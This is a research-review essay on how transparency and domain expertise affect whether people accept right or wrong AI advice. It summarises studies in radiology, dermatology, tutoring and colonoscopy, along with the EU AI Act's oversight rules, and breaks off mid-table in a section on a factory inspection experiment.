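The explanations that helped people tell right advice from wrong made the system's mistakes visible. In the mazes, a wrong answer came with a path that went through a wall. In the vehicle task, when the system was wrong, its chart left out a condition or gave the wrong figure for it. By contrast, the reasons given for a wrong diagnosis probably looked much like the reasons given for a right one. If people can't tell explanations of right and wrong advice apart, the explanations can only make them accept more or less advice overall.

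People also need something to compare the explanation with. The students in the vehicle task had a map of the actual conditions, and the people solving mazes could see the walls. An explanation that lists everything the system took into account allows this kind of comparison, because readers can notice what it omits. A short paragraph of reasons in favour of one diagnosis doesn't allow it, because readers expect such a paragraph to leave things out.

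Comparing the two has to be quicker than doing the whole task, or many people won't bother. The written directions through the maze were complete and accurate, but checking them was no quicker than solving the maze. Designers could test their own explanations by showing people explanations of both right and wrong advice, then measuring how often they accept each kind of advice and how long they take.

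X-ray software could meet some of these conditions. It could outline the suspected nodule, give its size and show an earlier film of the same lung, so the doctor could check in a few seconds whether the shadow was new. But comparing shadows on two chest films takes medical knowledge, unlike seeing that a path goes through a wall, which anyone can do.

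## What domain knowledge changes

Domain knowledge should help people recognise and reject wrong advice, but it may also make them so confident that they reject correct advice. Many researchers therefore expect novices to over-rely on AI and experts to under-rely on it. The evidence supports some of this, but the results depend partly on how researchers define an expert.

### Four things that studies call domain knowledge

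Some studies measure domain knowledge by credentials, such as a medical degree or a specialty in radiology, and others by years of experience. A third measure is tested skill, meaning how often a person gets the particular task right without help. A fourth is self-rated knowledge.

A doctor can have any one of these without the others. She might have practised for 30 years but rarely read a chest film, or think she reads them well and be wrong. Tested skill should matter most for catching wrong advice, because a doctor who would misread a film alone is unlikely to notice that the software has misread it too. But credentials and years are much easier to collect. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that medical studies typically separate experts from non-experts by years of experience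 or level of training.

In three experiments, participants made some decisions without AI, so it is possible to check whether the "experts" were any better at the task.

- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively.
- Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 German dermatologists whether skin lesions in photographs were benign or malignant.
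- Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 US clinicians and trainees to read children's records and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

| Study | Who counts as more expert | Their accuracy without AI | Accuracy of the others without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Trained tutors | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Küper and colleagues | Dermatologists with more than 5 years' experience | 64.1% | 63.5% |
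| Leroy and colleagues | Clinicians who had finished medical training | 68.2% | 65.0% |

The more expert group was at most about three percentage points better, and the tutors did slightly worse than the general public. The tutors were young, at 22 on average, and probably lost much of their advantage because everyone in that study first read guidelines on effective praise. The dermatologists saw only photographs, and the researchers counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, so the scores may be a poor measure of how well dermatologists do in a clinic.

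If the "experts" in these studies used advice differently, it is unlikely to be because they were better at the task. They may have felt more confident or thought that a professional should decide alone.

People who overrate their own skill also tend to reject correct advice, so researchers who group participants by self-rated skill could mistake an effect of overconfidence for an effect of domain knowledge.

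### Do experts catch more wrong advice?

*Do as AI say*, a 2021 chest X-ray study, is the best evidence here that domain knowledge affects how people respond to wrong advice. The table compares its radiologists with its internal and emergency medicine physicians on the two X-rays for which each participant received wrong advice.

| Diagnoses on the two films with wrong advice | Radiologists (138) | Other physicians (127) |
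|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| One right, one wrong | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Both right | 28.3% | 17.3% |

These figures imply that radiologists still misdiagnosed about 50% of the films that came with wrong advice, compared with about 62% for the other physicians.

Radiologists also did better than the other physicians when the advice was right. Their accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice, compared with about 38 points for the other physicians. The radiologists therefore seem to have been better at reading films in general, but no more resistant to wrong advice. Nobody read the films without advice, so it is unclear how many of the misdiagnoses the advice caused.

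The radiologists rated wrong advice much lower than correct advice, while the other physicians' ratings differed less. The radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labelled as AI-generated, although human experts had written all of it. The label had no significant effect on their diagnoses. Their knowledge seems to have helped them judge the quality of the advice more than it helped them use it.

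Radiologists with more years of experience diagnosed more films correctly overall. But neither experience nor any other trait the researchers measured significantly predicted which physicians would misdiagnose both of the films that came with wrong advice. Two such films per person are too few to show reliably who is easily misled, so this is only weak evidence that experience doesn't protect against wrong advice.

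In two of the cases, the abnormality was in a place where physicians often miss disease, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lung. Physicians were much less accurate in these cases when the advice was wrong than when it was right. To catch the errors, a physician had to know where physicians tend to make mistakes.

Leroy and colleagues report a larger difference between trained clinicians and trainees. Their software underlined behaviours in a child's record that matched the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis. Participants made the right decision 62.5% of the time when the suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

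| Decisions made with the software | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 11 of 16 right (69%) | 0 of 4 right |
| Training complete | 9 of 16 right (56%) | 4 of 6 right (67%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 32 right (62.5%) | 4 of 10 right (40.0%) |

Leroy and colleagues conclude that the trainees were prone to automation bias, while the trained clinicians were productively sceptical, though perhaps sometimes too much so. The two groups' patterns differed significantly (p = 0.031), but the overall difference between right and wrong suggestions was not statistically significant.

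The evidence that the trainees over-relied on the software comes from only four decisions. Six of the ten decisions with a wrong suggestion also concerned the same child, and a sentence saying that the child had autism had been left in the record by mistake. The software suggested that the child did not have autism, and only two of the six participants overruled it. The other four may have trusted the software over the notes, or they may not have read that far. Either would be worrying, but a case whose record states the diagnosis is a poor test of clinical knowledge.

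In *Can Less Be More?*, De Vries, Franke and Schrills asked 11 physicians and 10 medical students to diagnose and treat children's forearm fractures with two versions of a support system. The abstract suggests that only novices tended to over-rely on the less automated version, but none of the differences between the groups was significant. The paper also cites a systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, which found that both experts and novices are susceptible to automation bias, but novices more so, which is a reasonable reading of the X-ray study too.

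### Do experts reject more right advice?

Chen and colleagues describe their results as over-reliance by novices and under-reliance by experts. The AI in their tutoring study was a version of GPT-4, and its verdicts were right 80% of the time. The table shows how often each group accepted the AI's advice when it gave a verdict with no explanation.

| | Trained tutors | Online panel |
|---|---|---|
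| Right advice accepted | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Final decisions right | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Discrimination (d-prime) | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The tutors accepted less wrong advice and rejected more right advice. But they told right advice from wrong about as well as the other group did, since d-prime, calculated here from the group averages, is almost the same for both. The tutors had a higher threshold for accepting advice. Because the AI was usually right, this lowered their accuracy, though it would have raised it slightly if the AI had been right only half the time.

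Over-reliance in this study needs careful interpretation, because people often made the same mistakes without the AI. On items that the AI would have got wrong, tutors working without it gave the wrong answer 51.6% of the time and the panel 53.6%. Seeing the AI's wrong verdict raised these figures by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for the panel. The tutors were less swayed by the AI, but most of the wrong advice they accepted matched mistakes they tended to make anyway.

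One experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 301 lay people with 70 national security professionals who regularly made forecasts. The professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

It is unclear how much the professionals knew about some of the questions, though this result is often taken as a warning about experts. The experiment included guessing a person's weight as well as making forecasts, and someone who forecasts world events for a living has no obvious advantage at guessing weight. The professionals may have carried confidence from one kind of judgement to another, which would be a problem with credentials more than with domain knowledge.

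Lay people in the same series of experiments also under-used good advice. In an earlier experiment, 202 of them guessed a person's weight from a photograph and could revise their guess after seeing an estimate of 163 pounds. The true weight was 164 pounds. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the estimate if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. In Logg and colleagues' comparison, experts under-used good advice more than lay people did.

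The dermatologists under-relied on the AI far more than the tutors did. Küper and colleagues told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 lesions. The dermatologists' relative AI reliance was 10%, because they corrected only 139 of the 1,384 wrong first answers that the AI had rightly contradicted. Their relative self-reliance was 86% (487 of 569 cases). Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, but always following the AI would have given them 79%.

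Experience made little difference to how much dermatologists relied on the AI's advice. Those with more years of practice trusted the AI slightly less and moved less towards its advice. But the estimated effect through trust was small. Twenty more years of practice would lower the weight of advice by only about 0.02, or 2% of the distance between the dermatologist's answer and the AI's. Dermatologists with five years' experience or less gained 0.7 points of accuracy from the AI, and those with more gained 1.1 points, but the difference was not significant. The study included no lay people, so it can't show whether participants were so reluctant to follow the advice because they were dermatologists.

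### Experts notice early errors

One reason experts reject advice is that they can see more of a system's mistakes. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested how the timing of those mistakes affects trust. They recruited people who had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology and others who knew little or nothing about the subject. The analysis covered 111 participants, who looked at 40 photographs of insects and similar animals. For each photograph, a simulated AI named the animal and highlighted the parts that supposedly identified it.

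The AI named only 19 of the 40 correctly. Half of the participants saw all the correct names first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. Everyone rated their trust after every five photographs.

The order of the correct and incorrect names made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the AI throughout and overestimated its accuracy. The entomologists who saw correct names first began with high trust and lowered it as the mistakes appeared. Those who first saw the mistakes reported much lower trust on average, and it rose only slightly during the long run of correct names that followed. Eleven of these 27 entomologists wrote that they did not trust the system at all, and only eight said their trust had increased. One said the AI had become much better towards the end, but that its early errors had been "too scandalous".

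Nourani and colleagues warn that early errors can make experts permanently distrust a system. But the experts were probably right to distrust an AI that was wrong more often than right, so the novices made the bigger mistake. The experts' reaction would be harmful if a good system happened to make its few errors in the first week. This could easily happen when a hospital introduces new X-ray software, because its radiologists are the people most likely to notice the errors.

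The experiment measured trust, and participants didn't make decisions with the AI's help, so it can't show that the entomologists would have rejected correct names. Nourani and colleagues also suggest that novices might react the same way if they could recognise the errors. In that case, early errors would matter more to experts only because experts recognise them.

### Why experts gain less from advice

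Jackson and colleagues counted the results of 45 medical studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Expertise was the factor these studies examined most often, in 34 of the 45.

| What the studies compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Improvement in performance with AI | 6 found a larger gain for non-experts, 2 found a larger gain for experts, and 9 found similar gains |
| How often people followed the AI | 5 found that experts followed it less, and 5 found no clear relationship |
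| Attitudes to the AI | 4 found that experts trusted it less or thought it less helpful, and 1 found no relationship with trust |

The most common result was that experts and non-experts gained about equally. Where there was a difference, non-experts usually gained more. Küper and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Krakowski and colleagues, which similarly found that clinicians at every level can benefit from AI and that those with limited experience benefit most.

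Counts like these give a small study the same weight as a large one and don't show how big the differences were. The "non-experts" were health professionals with relevant clinical knowledge, such as residents, so the review can't show how a lay person would compare. The figures for following the AI, like any agreement rate, don't show whether people were right to follow it.

Experts can gain less from AI advice without using it badly, because they have fewer mistakes for the AI to correct. Suppose a resident and a specialist each read 100 films with software that is right on 80. Alone, the resident is right on 60 and the specialist on 90, and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's. When the software disagrees with them, both switch to its reading half of the time if it is right and a third of the time if they are right.

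| | Resident | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the software | 60 | 90 |
| Reader wrong, software right | 32 | 8 |
| Mistakes corrected | 16 | 4 |
| Reader right, software wrong | 12 | 18 |
| Right readings given up | 4 | 6 |
| Right with the software | 72 | 88 |

The resident gains 12 correct readings and the specialist loses two, although their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are identical. The specialist should be warier of the software's advice than the resident, because when she and the software disagree, she is usually right. If she accepted only a quarter of the software's corrections to her errors but gave up just one of her own correct readings, she would finish with 91 correct readings.

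Experts who follow advice less often may therefore be acting sensibly. The dermatologists were not, because the AI was more accurate than they were, and neither were the tutors. How much a person defers should depend on how their accuracy on the task compares with the system's, and a job title is only a rough guide to that.

### Physicians trained in AI

Experts might handle wrong advice better if they also knew about AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use language models and evaluate their output. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians, 50 according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, to two groups. The graders did not know which group each physician was in.

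The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received recommendations without errors and scored about 85%. The other group, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases, scored about 73%. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the gap on them was about twice as large as the overall gap.

This shows that physicians with a medical degree and a course on AI can still be misled by bad advice. Because everyone in the trial had both, the results can't show whether either one helped. To find out whether the AI training helped, the researchers would have needed a group of physicians without it.

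The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the final scores may not show whether the erroneous recommendations misled physicians or whether those physicians only missed out on the good recommendations that helped the others. Only the first is over-reliance. A physician who ignored ChatGPT altogether could still have scored lower than one who received a correct answer.

### Whether skill lasts when AI does the work

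Even if domain knowledge helps people catch errors now, they may lose some of it by working with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this happened to doctors at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, but doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it.

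The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The doctors were highly experienced and, by credentials and years of practice, as expert as before, so only a test of their unaided performance could reveal a decline.

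The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. The two periods involved different patients, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the second group may have had fewer adenomas to find. Critics also pointed out that the centres performed many more colonoscopies after they introduced AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Comparing these centres with similar ones that had no AI in the same months would have helped rule out such causes.

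Doctors who had done thousands of colonoscopies also seem unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marker and searched the screen less actively when it was absent. An adenoma missed through inattention is just as serious for the patient, but practice without AI might quickly reverse the lapse.

The colonoscopy study didn't measure how doctors responded to wrong advice, but a doctor who searches less actively would probably also be less likely to notice a growth that the AI had failed to mark. Such errors of omission would become more common and would be hard to detect, because nothing on the screen would prompt anyone to check.

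### What knowledge protects against

Domain knowledge protects people best against AI errors they would recognise on their own, such as a rib mistaken for a nodule. It helps much less with cases that are hard for both the user and the software, such as disease hidden behind the heart. Software trained on radiologists' readings may even have learned to miss the same findings that radiologists miss.

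People can also know a domain well without knowing how accurate the AI is or how their own accuracy compares. The dermatologists were experts and had heard the AI's accuracy, but most of them still kept wrong answers that it had correctly contradicted. They may not have realised that they were right on fewer than two-thirds of the photographs.

A hospital could give its doctors that information by having them read a set of films with known diagnoses before it introduces the software. It would then know which doctors are more accurate than the software and on which kinds of film. Their specialty and years of service would not reveal this. Repeating the test each year with new films, again without the software, would show whether their skill was declining.

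## The argument for combining transparency with domain knowledge

Supporters of combining transparency with domain knowledge think that each supplies what the other lacks. Their argument has four premises:

1. People accept wrong advice and reject right advice because they can't tell the two apart.
2. Transparency gives them signs of error in the particular case.
3. Only a user who knows the domain can read those signs.
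4. Transparency and domain knowledge are therefore each worth more with the other, and together they work better than other remedies.

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand who used chest X-ray software every day and with 10 AI experts. Both groups wanted software to explain its reasons and limits, but neither thought doctors needed to understand the whole algorithm. One radiologist said that she and her colleagues had learned what the software often got wrong and double-checked those findings. Another, with 28 years in radiology, thought newly graduated doctors were more likely to accept its output without question. The interviews recorded opinions, not decisions, so they show that practitioners find the argument for combining transparency with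 domain knowledge plausible, but not that it is true.

### Failing to tell, or failing to look

The case for the first premise is that people who can't tell right advice from wrong can accept less wrong advice only by rejecting more right advice, and vice versa. A single scale from distrust to trust hides this trade-off. *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence* (Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), a review of research on human-AI teams, puts extreme distrust at one end of a spectrum and extreme complacency at the other, with "algorithmic vigilance" as the ideal midpoint. But a doctor who accepts half of the software's readings at random is also in the middle, even though she accepts about half of the wrong readings and rejects about half of the right ones.

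Some people accept wrong advice that they could have recognised as wrong, because they don't check it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to make an effort as AI gets more accurate, so they can make worse decisions with a better AI. He tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who used AI recommendations to review nearly 8,000 résumés for a software engineering job. The recruiters all had extensive experience in the sector and an incentive to choose the best candidates. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, recruiters with better AI worked faster and delegated more to it, while others learned the AI's weaknesses and improved their own performance to compensate.

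Checking advice less often is partly sensible when the advice is usually good. But the recruiters' knowledge of hiring could not help them catch errors they didn't look for, and a more detailed explanation would not have helped unless they read it.

A supporter of the argument could reply that transparency also affects effort. In the maze experiments, people checked the AI's answer more often when a highlighted path made checking quick. This is a good reply where a quick check exists, but it doesn't cover the doctor who suspects that a reading is wrong and signs it anyway to avoid responsibility. The premise is therefore true of many mistakes, but not all.

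### Signs of error in a particular case

Much of what counts as transparency gives no sign that a particular recommendation is wrong. This is true of an overall accuracy figure and of the fluent reasons for wrong diagnoses that Khanna and colleagues' medical students saw. *Human-AI Teaming*, a 2022 report by the National Academies in the US, adds that when people have little time to decide, they depend on what the display shows about the system's current actions, and explanations mainly help them understand the system better in future.

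*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which more transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation, but also made them depend on it more. These averages across studies don't show whether people caught more errors or accepted more advice from systems that were usually right. The meta-analysis also covered several kinds of transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the algorithm.

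Some evidence suggests that explanations can reveal errors. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in human-AI teams* reports experiments with 239 people on a criminal justice task. People who saw only explanations were better at overriding the system's wrong decisions, but most forms of transparency did not change overall accuracy. The improvement may have been too small to affect it, or people may also have overridden more correct decisions.

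Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) give a clearer example of a useful sign in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 26 people in the US either to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or to guess someone's profession from a biography. Most participants had graduate degrees and experience with AI, but none were specialists in the task. Each person decided 16 cases alone and then again with an AI, while thinking aloud. The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes, so its advice was right in 10 of the 16 cases.

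For half of the cases, participants saw which features had influenced the AI, as a bar chart or highlighted words. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. The table adds up the decisions participants made with these examples in both tasks.

| The AI's record on the two examples | Advice right: correct final decisions | Advice wrong: correct final decisions |
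|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 87 of 93 (94%) | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Right on one | 27 of 37 (73%) | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Wrong on both | No such cases | 20 of 23 (87%) |

When the AI had been wrong on both examples, its advice on the new case was always wrong, and participants nearly always reached the correct answer. When it had been correct on only one, its advice was correct 63% of the time, the same rate as in the whole study. Seeing a mixed pair therefore couldn't help people judge the advice, but it still seems to have made them reject correct advice more often.

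When the AI's advice was right, participants made 114 correct decisions out of 130, whether they saw features (feature weights or highlighted words) or examples. When it was wrong, they made 16 correct decisions out of 78 with features and 34 with examples. Overall, they were right 62.5% of the time with features, the same as if they had always followed the AI, and 71% with examples. Working alone, they had been right about 60% of the time. The examples led to complementary performance by helping people reject wrong advice without making them less likely to follow right advice.

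The study was small, and Chen and colleagues call its statistics exploratory. Thinking aloud probably made participants pay more attention than usual. The AI's answer always came with an explanation, so the results can't show how much the examples improved on a recommendation alone. They still show that transparency can include a strong sign that the AI is wrong in a particular case, and that the choice of what to disclose matters a great deal.

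### Who can read the signs

From what participants said aloud, Chen and colleagues identified three "pathways" by which people came to override the AI.

One participant had a strong intuition about the outcome. They knew something about truck drivers, thought that those hauling private goods earned well, and said they would ignore the AI's prediction. Someone with this kind of knowledge doesn't need an explanation of the AI's prediction.

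People also used their intuition about the features to find fault with an explanation. One participant noticed that the AI had picked out "university" in a biography but not "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not primarily a professor. The participant used both the explanation and their own knowledge, as the argument predicts.

The last kind of intuition was about the AI's limits, as when people saw that it had been wrong on both examples. Noticing this takes very little domain knowledge, so Chen and colleagues expected examples to be especially helpful to people who knew little about the task. Such people would struggle to form a strong view of the outcome or to judge the AI's use of features.

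This is a serious problem for the claim that only knowledgeable users can recognize signs that the AI may be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite the five participants who scored lowest when working alone, whose average accuracy rose from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. But 52.5% is only 21 of 40 decisions, and people chosen for low scores tend to do better the next time anyway. These five would also have scored 62.5% by always following the AI. The stronger evidence is that anyone can see that the AI got two similar cases wrong, just as anyone can see that a path goes through a wall.

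A supporter can reply that such convenient signs are rare. Even when people saw examples, the AI had been wrong on both examples in only 23 of the 78 cases where its advice was wrong. In the other cases, a person had to judge whether the examples were really similar or notice something else. One participant rejected the AI's answer, "teacher", because the biography mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, and so did both examples, which were about professors. Recognising a similarity like this takes some knowledge, and on a chest X-ray it would take much more. It is reasonable to assume that domain knowledge lets people read more of the signs, but not that people without it can read none.

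Knowledge can also lead people to see signs of error that aren't there. When participants had answered correctly on their own and the AI was also right, they still switched to a wrong answer in 6 of 95 cases after seeing feature weights or highlights, mostly because they disagreed with some detail of the explanation. This happened in none of the 88 comparable cases where the explanation used examples. A person may know that occupation affects income without knowing exactly how much, so a chart of exact weights prompts objections that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

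### Why explanations fail experts

Even domain experts often can't use the explanations they get. In the doctoral thesis *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) attributes this to several problems.

Many explanations require technical skills outside the expert's field. In one study that Simkute describes, public administrators in education and employment received interactive charts, maps and diagrams that showed patterns in their data, but the design was not accessible to them. An expert in employment policy may understand why someone has been out of work for a year but not know how to read a plot of feature weights.

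Other explanations don't match the way experts reason. Physicians using AI to help predict breast cancer were accustomed to comparing a patient with past cases, but the AI's output gave them no access to such cases. Experts also tend to ignore an explanation that is too simple, either because it only repeats what they already know or because it leaves out medical detail.

Experts may also trust a system simply because it offers an explanation, even one they can't understand. They are also less likely to question advice that agrees with their own view. Simkute cites air traffic controllers who relied more on automation when it matched what they expected. This confirmation bias is a particular problem for the argument, because a doctor who misreads a film the same way the software does will probably find its explanation convincing.

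Some of Simkute's evidence comes from older research on automation in fields such as aviation, and it may not all apply to modern AI. These faults may also be specific to particular explanations. A designer who knows how radiologists work could show them similar past films instead of feature weights. Simkute similarly proposes explanations that suit the expert's way of making decisions, the level of risk and the time available.

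This reply saves the premise but makes it harder to test. If experts in an experiment do not benefit from an explanation, a supporter can always say it was the wrong kind. To avoid this, supporters would have to say in advance which explanations should help which experts, and why.

### What an explanation is worth to an expert and a novice

An invented example shows how domain knowledge could make an explanation more valuable. Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes/no cases and is right on 80, and an expert and a novice see the same explanations. The explanations look sound to both readers in 90% of the cases where the advice is right. Where the advice is wrong, they look sound to the expert in 40% of cases and to the novice in 85%.

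| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Looks sound, advice right | 72 | 72 |
| Looks sound, advice wrong | 8 | 17 |
| Looks unsound, advice right | 8 | 8 |
| Looks unsound, advice wrong | 12 | 3 |
| Chance that advice is right if its explanation looks unsound | 40% | 73% |
| Best response to an unsound-looking explanation | Reject the advice | Accept it anyway |
| Final accuracy | 84% | 80% |

The expert should reject the 20 recommendations whose explanations look unsound to her, because 12 of those recommendations are wrong. This raises her accuracy from 80% to 84%. The novice finds 11 explanations unsound, but 8 of those recommendations are right. Rejecting all 11 would lower his accuracy to 75%, so he should accept every recommendation, and the explanations don't improve his accuracy.

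The expert's advantage depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is right 95% of the time, and explanations look sound to her as often as before, its advice is still right in 76% of the cases where the explanation looks unsound. Rejecting the advice in those cases would lower her accuracy from 95% to 88.5%. With these figures, rejecting advice when the explanation looks unsound improves the expert's accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time, and the novice's only if it is right less than 60% of the time.

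Even with a very accurate AI, an unsound-looking explanation is a good reason to look at the film again, since the chance of an error has risen from 5% to 24%. But experts who reject the advice whenever they find a flaw in the explanation will do worse than the AI alone.

### When knowledge replaces transparency

The example leaves out the expert's own reading of the film. Suppose her reading alone gives her reason to doubt 10% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. She can then reach 84% without transparency.

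If she also sees the explanations, the benefit depends on whether they reveal different errors than her own reading does. Suppose her reading and the explanations raise doubts independently of each other, both when the advice is right and when it is wrong. With the 80%-accurate AI, she does best to reject advice only when both make her doubt it, which makes her 86.4% accurate. The explanations now add 2.4 percentage points instead of 4. If they raise doubts only in the cases she already doubted, they add nothing.

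Domain knowledge therefore has two opposite effects on the value of an explanation. It helps the user read the explanation, but it also gives her other ways to find the same errors. The fourth premise depends on the first effect being larger. This is most likely when an explanation points out something the expert would have missed, such as a faint shadow behind the heart, and least likely when it describes what she has already seen. Only an experiment that varies both transparency and domain knowledge can show which effect is larger.

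The example also understates the value of domain knowledge, because rejecting wrong advice is enough to get the right answer only in a yes/no task. If there are five possible diagnoses, the expert has to find the right one herself. If she rejects the advice in the 20 cases where the explanation looked unsound to her, she loses 8 right answers, so she does better overall only if she finds the correct diagnosis in more than 8 of the other 12. A novice who knew that the advice was wrong would still have to guess. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person and an AI that exchange information can also arrive at an answer that neither gave at first. An expert is much better placed to do this than a novice.

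### Other forms of transparency

Even if explanations help experts more than novices, combining transparency with domain knowledge may not work better than other remedies, which the first three premises don't cover.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that designers should not equate transparency with explanations. They suggest that users may benefit more from seeing the system's confidence and measures of its performance, and from dynamic task allocation, which shifts work between the person and the system as conditions change. They expect these methods to keep people vigilant considerably better than explanations do.

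The invented example shows why they might be right about confidence. The expert worked out from the explanations that 20 pieces of advice each had only a 40% chance of being right. If the software displayed an accurate "40%" on those cases, the novice could reject that advice and reach 84% too. He would need no domain knowledge, and neither of them would have to read an explanation.

A supporter of explanations can reply that a confidence figure helps only if it is accurate. When software is confidently wrong, an explanation might still reveal the mistake to someone who knows the domain. That is a good reason to show both, but not evidence that explanations are better. Zerilli and colleagues' proposal also needs testing, since they make it in a review and say only that these methods "may ultimately" be more useful.

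They also think that reducing aversion to AI will matter more in the long run than reducing excessive enthusiasm for it. This fits the calculation for the AI that is right 95% of the time, where the expert's objections to its explanations were usually mistaken. As systems improve, rejecting correct advice could become the more common error, and explanations that give experts more to object to might make it worse.

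### The same combination in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires both transparency and competent users for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as a hospital or an employer. The system must also come with clear and complete instructions.

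Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, deals with the people who oversee the system. The provider, usually the company that developed it, must supply it in a way that enables them to:

- understand its capacities and limitations
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
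- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 requires deployers to give this job to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The provider is therefore responsible for making the system interpretable, and the deployer for choosing people with the skills to interpret it.

The Act's requirements come close to combining transparency with domain knowledge, but they are less specific. Article 26 leaves open whether competence means knowing the domain, the AI system or both. A hospital could perhaps argue that a technician who had taken a course on the software was competent even if she couldn't read a chest X-ray. Article 13 doesn't require reasons for each recommendation, and accurate information about the system's performance and limits might sometimes be enough to make its output interpretable.

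Article 14 names over-reliance as a risk but not under-reliance. It lets people override the system but does not require any check that they do so only when it is wrong. Making people aware of automation bias may also just make them warier of all the system's advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A hospital that gives its radiologists twice as many films to read could increase over-reliance, however clear the software's display is.

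These requirements don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. This later date matters for most hospitals with X-ray software.

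## Experiments on transparency and domain knowledge together

The AI Act asks for interpretable output and competent overseers, but only experiments can show whether the two together reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test has four groups: experts with a transparent system, experts with an opaque one, and novices with each. Researchers should randomly assign which version each person sees. They can then compare how much transparency helps experts with how much it helps novices. Suppose explanations raise radiologists' accuracy from 80% to 85% and lay people's from 60% to 65%. The radiologists with explanations are the most accurate, but their knowledge hasn't made the explanations more useful.

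The system has to give both right and wrong advice so that researchers can count how often each group accepts each kind. They also need to measure domain knowledge, ideally by how well people do the task without AI. To test whether combining transparency with domain knowledge is the most effective remedy for over-reliance and under-reliance, other groups would have to try other remedies on the same cases.

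Testing whether transparency affects experts and novices differently takes many participants. The test compares transparency's effect on experts with its effect on novices, and with equal groups, the margin of error for the difference between these effects is twice that for transparency's average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect would therefore take four times as many participants as detecting the average effect itself. A study that finds no significant difference between experts and novices may be too small to detect one.

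None of the following experiments meets all of these requirements. Many lack a whole group. For example, Khanna and colleagues' experiment with medical students had no novices.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and non-experts

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) come closest to a fair test in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They expected that explanations would let experts compare the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge, so that experts would follow right advice and overrule wrong advice more often.

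In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, with an average of 13.8 years' work experience, inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component. An AI scored each board's quality from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. Some of them also saw a heatmap that highlighted where the AI had detected a possible defect. Everyone could compare the board with a photograph of a faultless one. Later that year, 288 online workers in the US did the same task, again either with or without the heatmap.

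| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, score only (151) | 92.9% | 65.8% | 81.4% |
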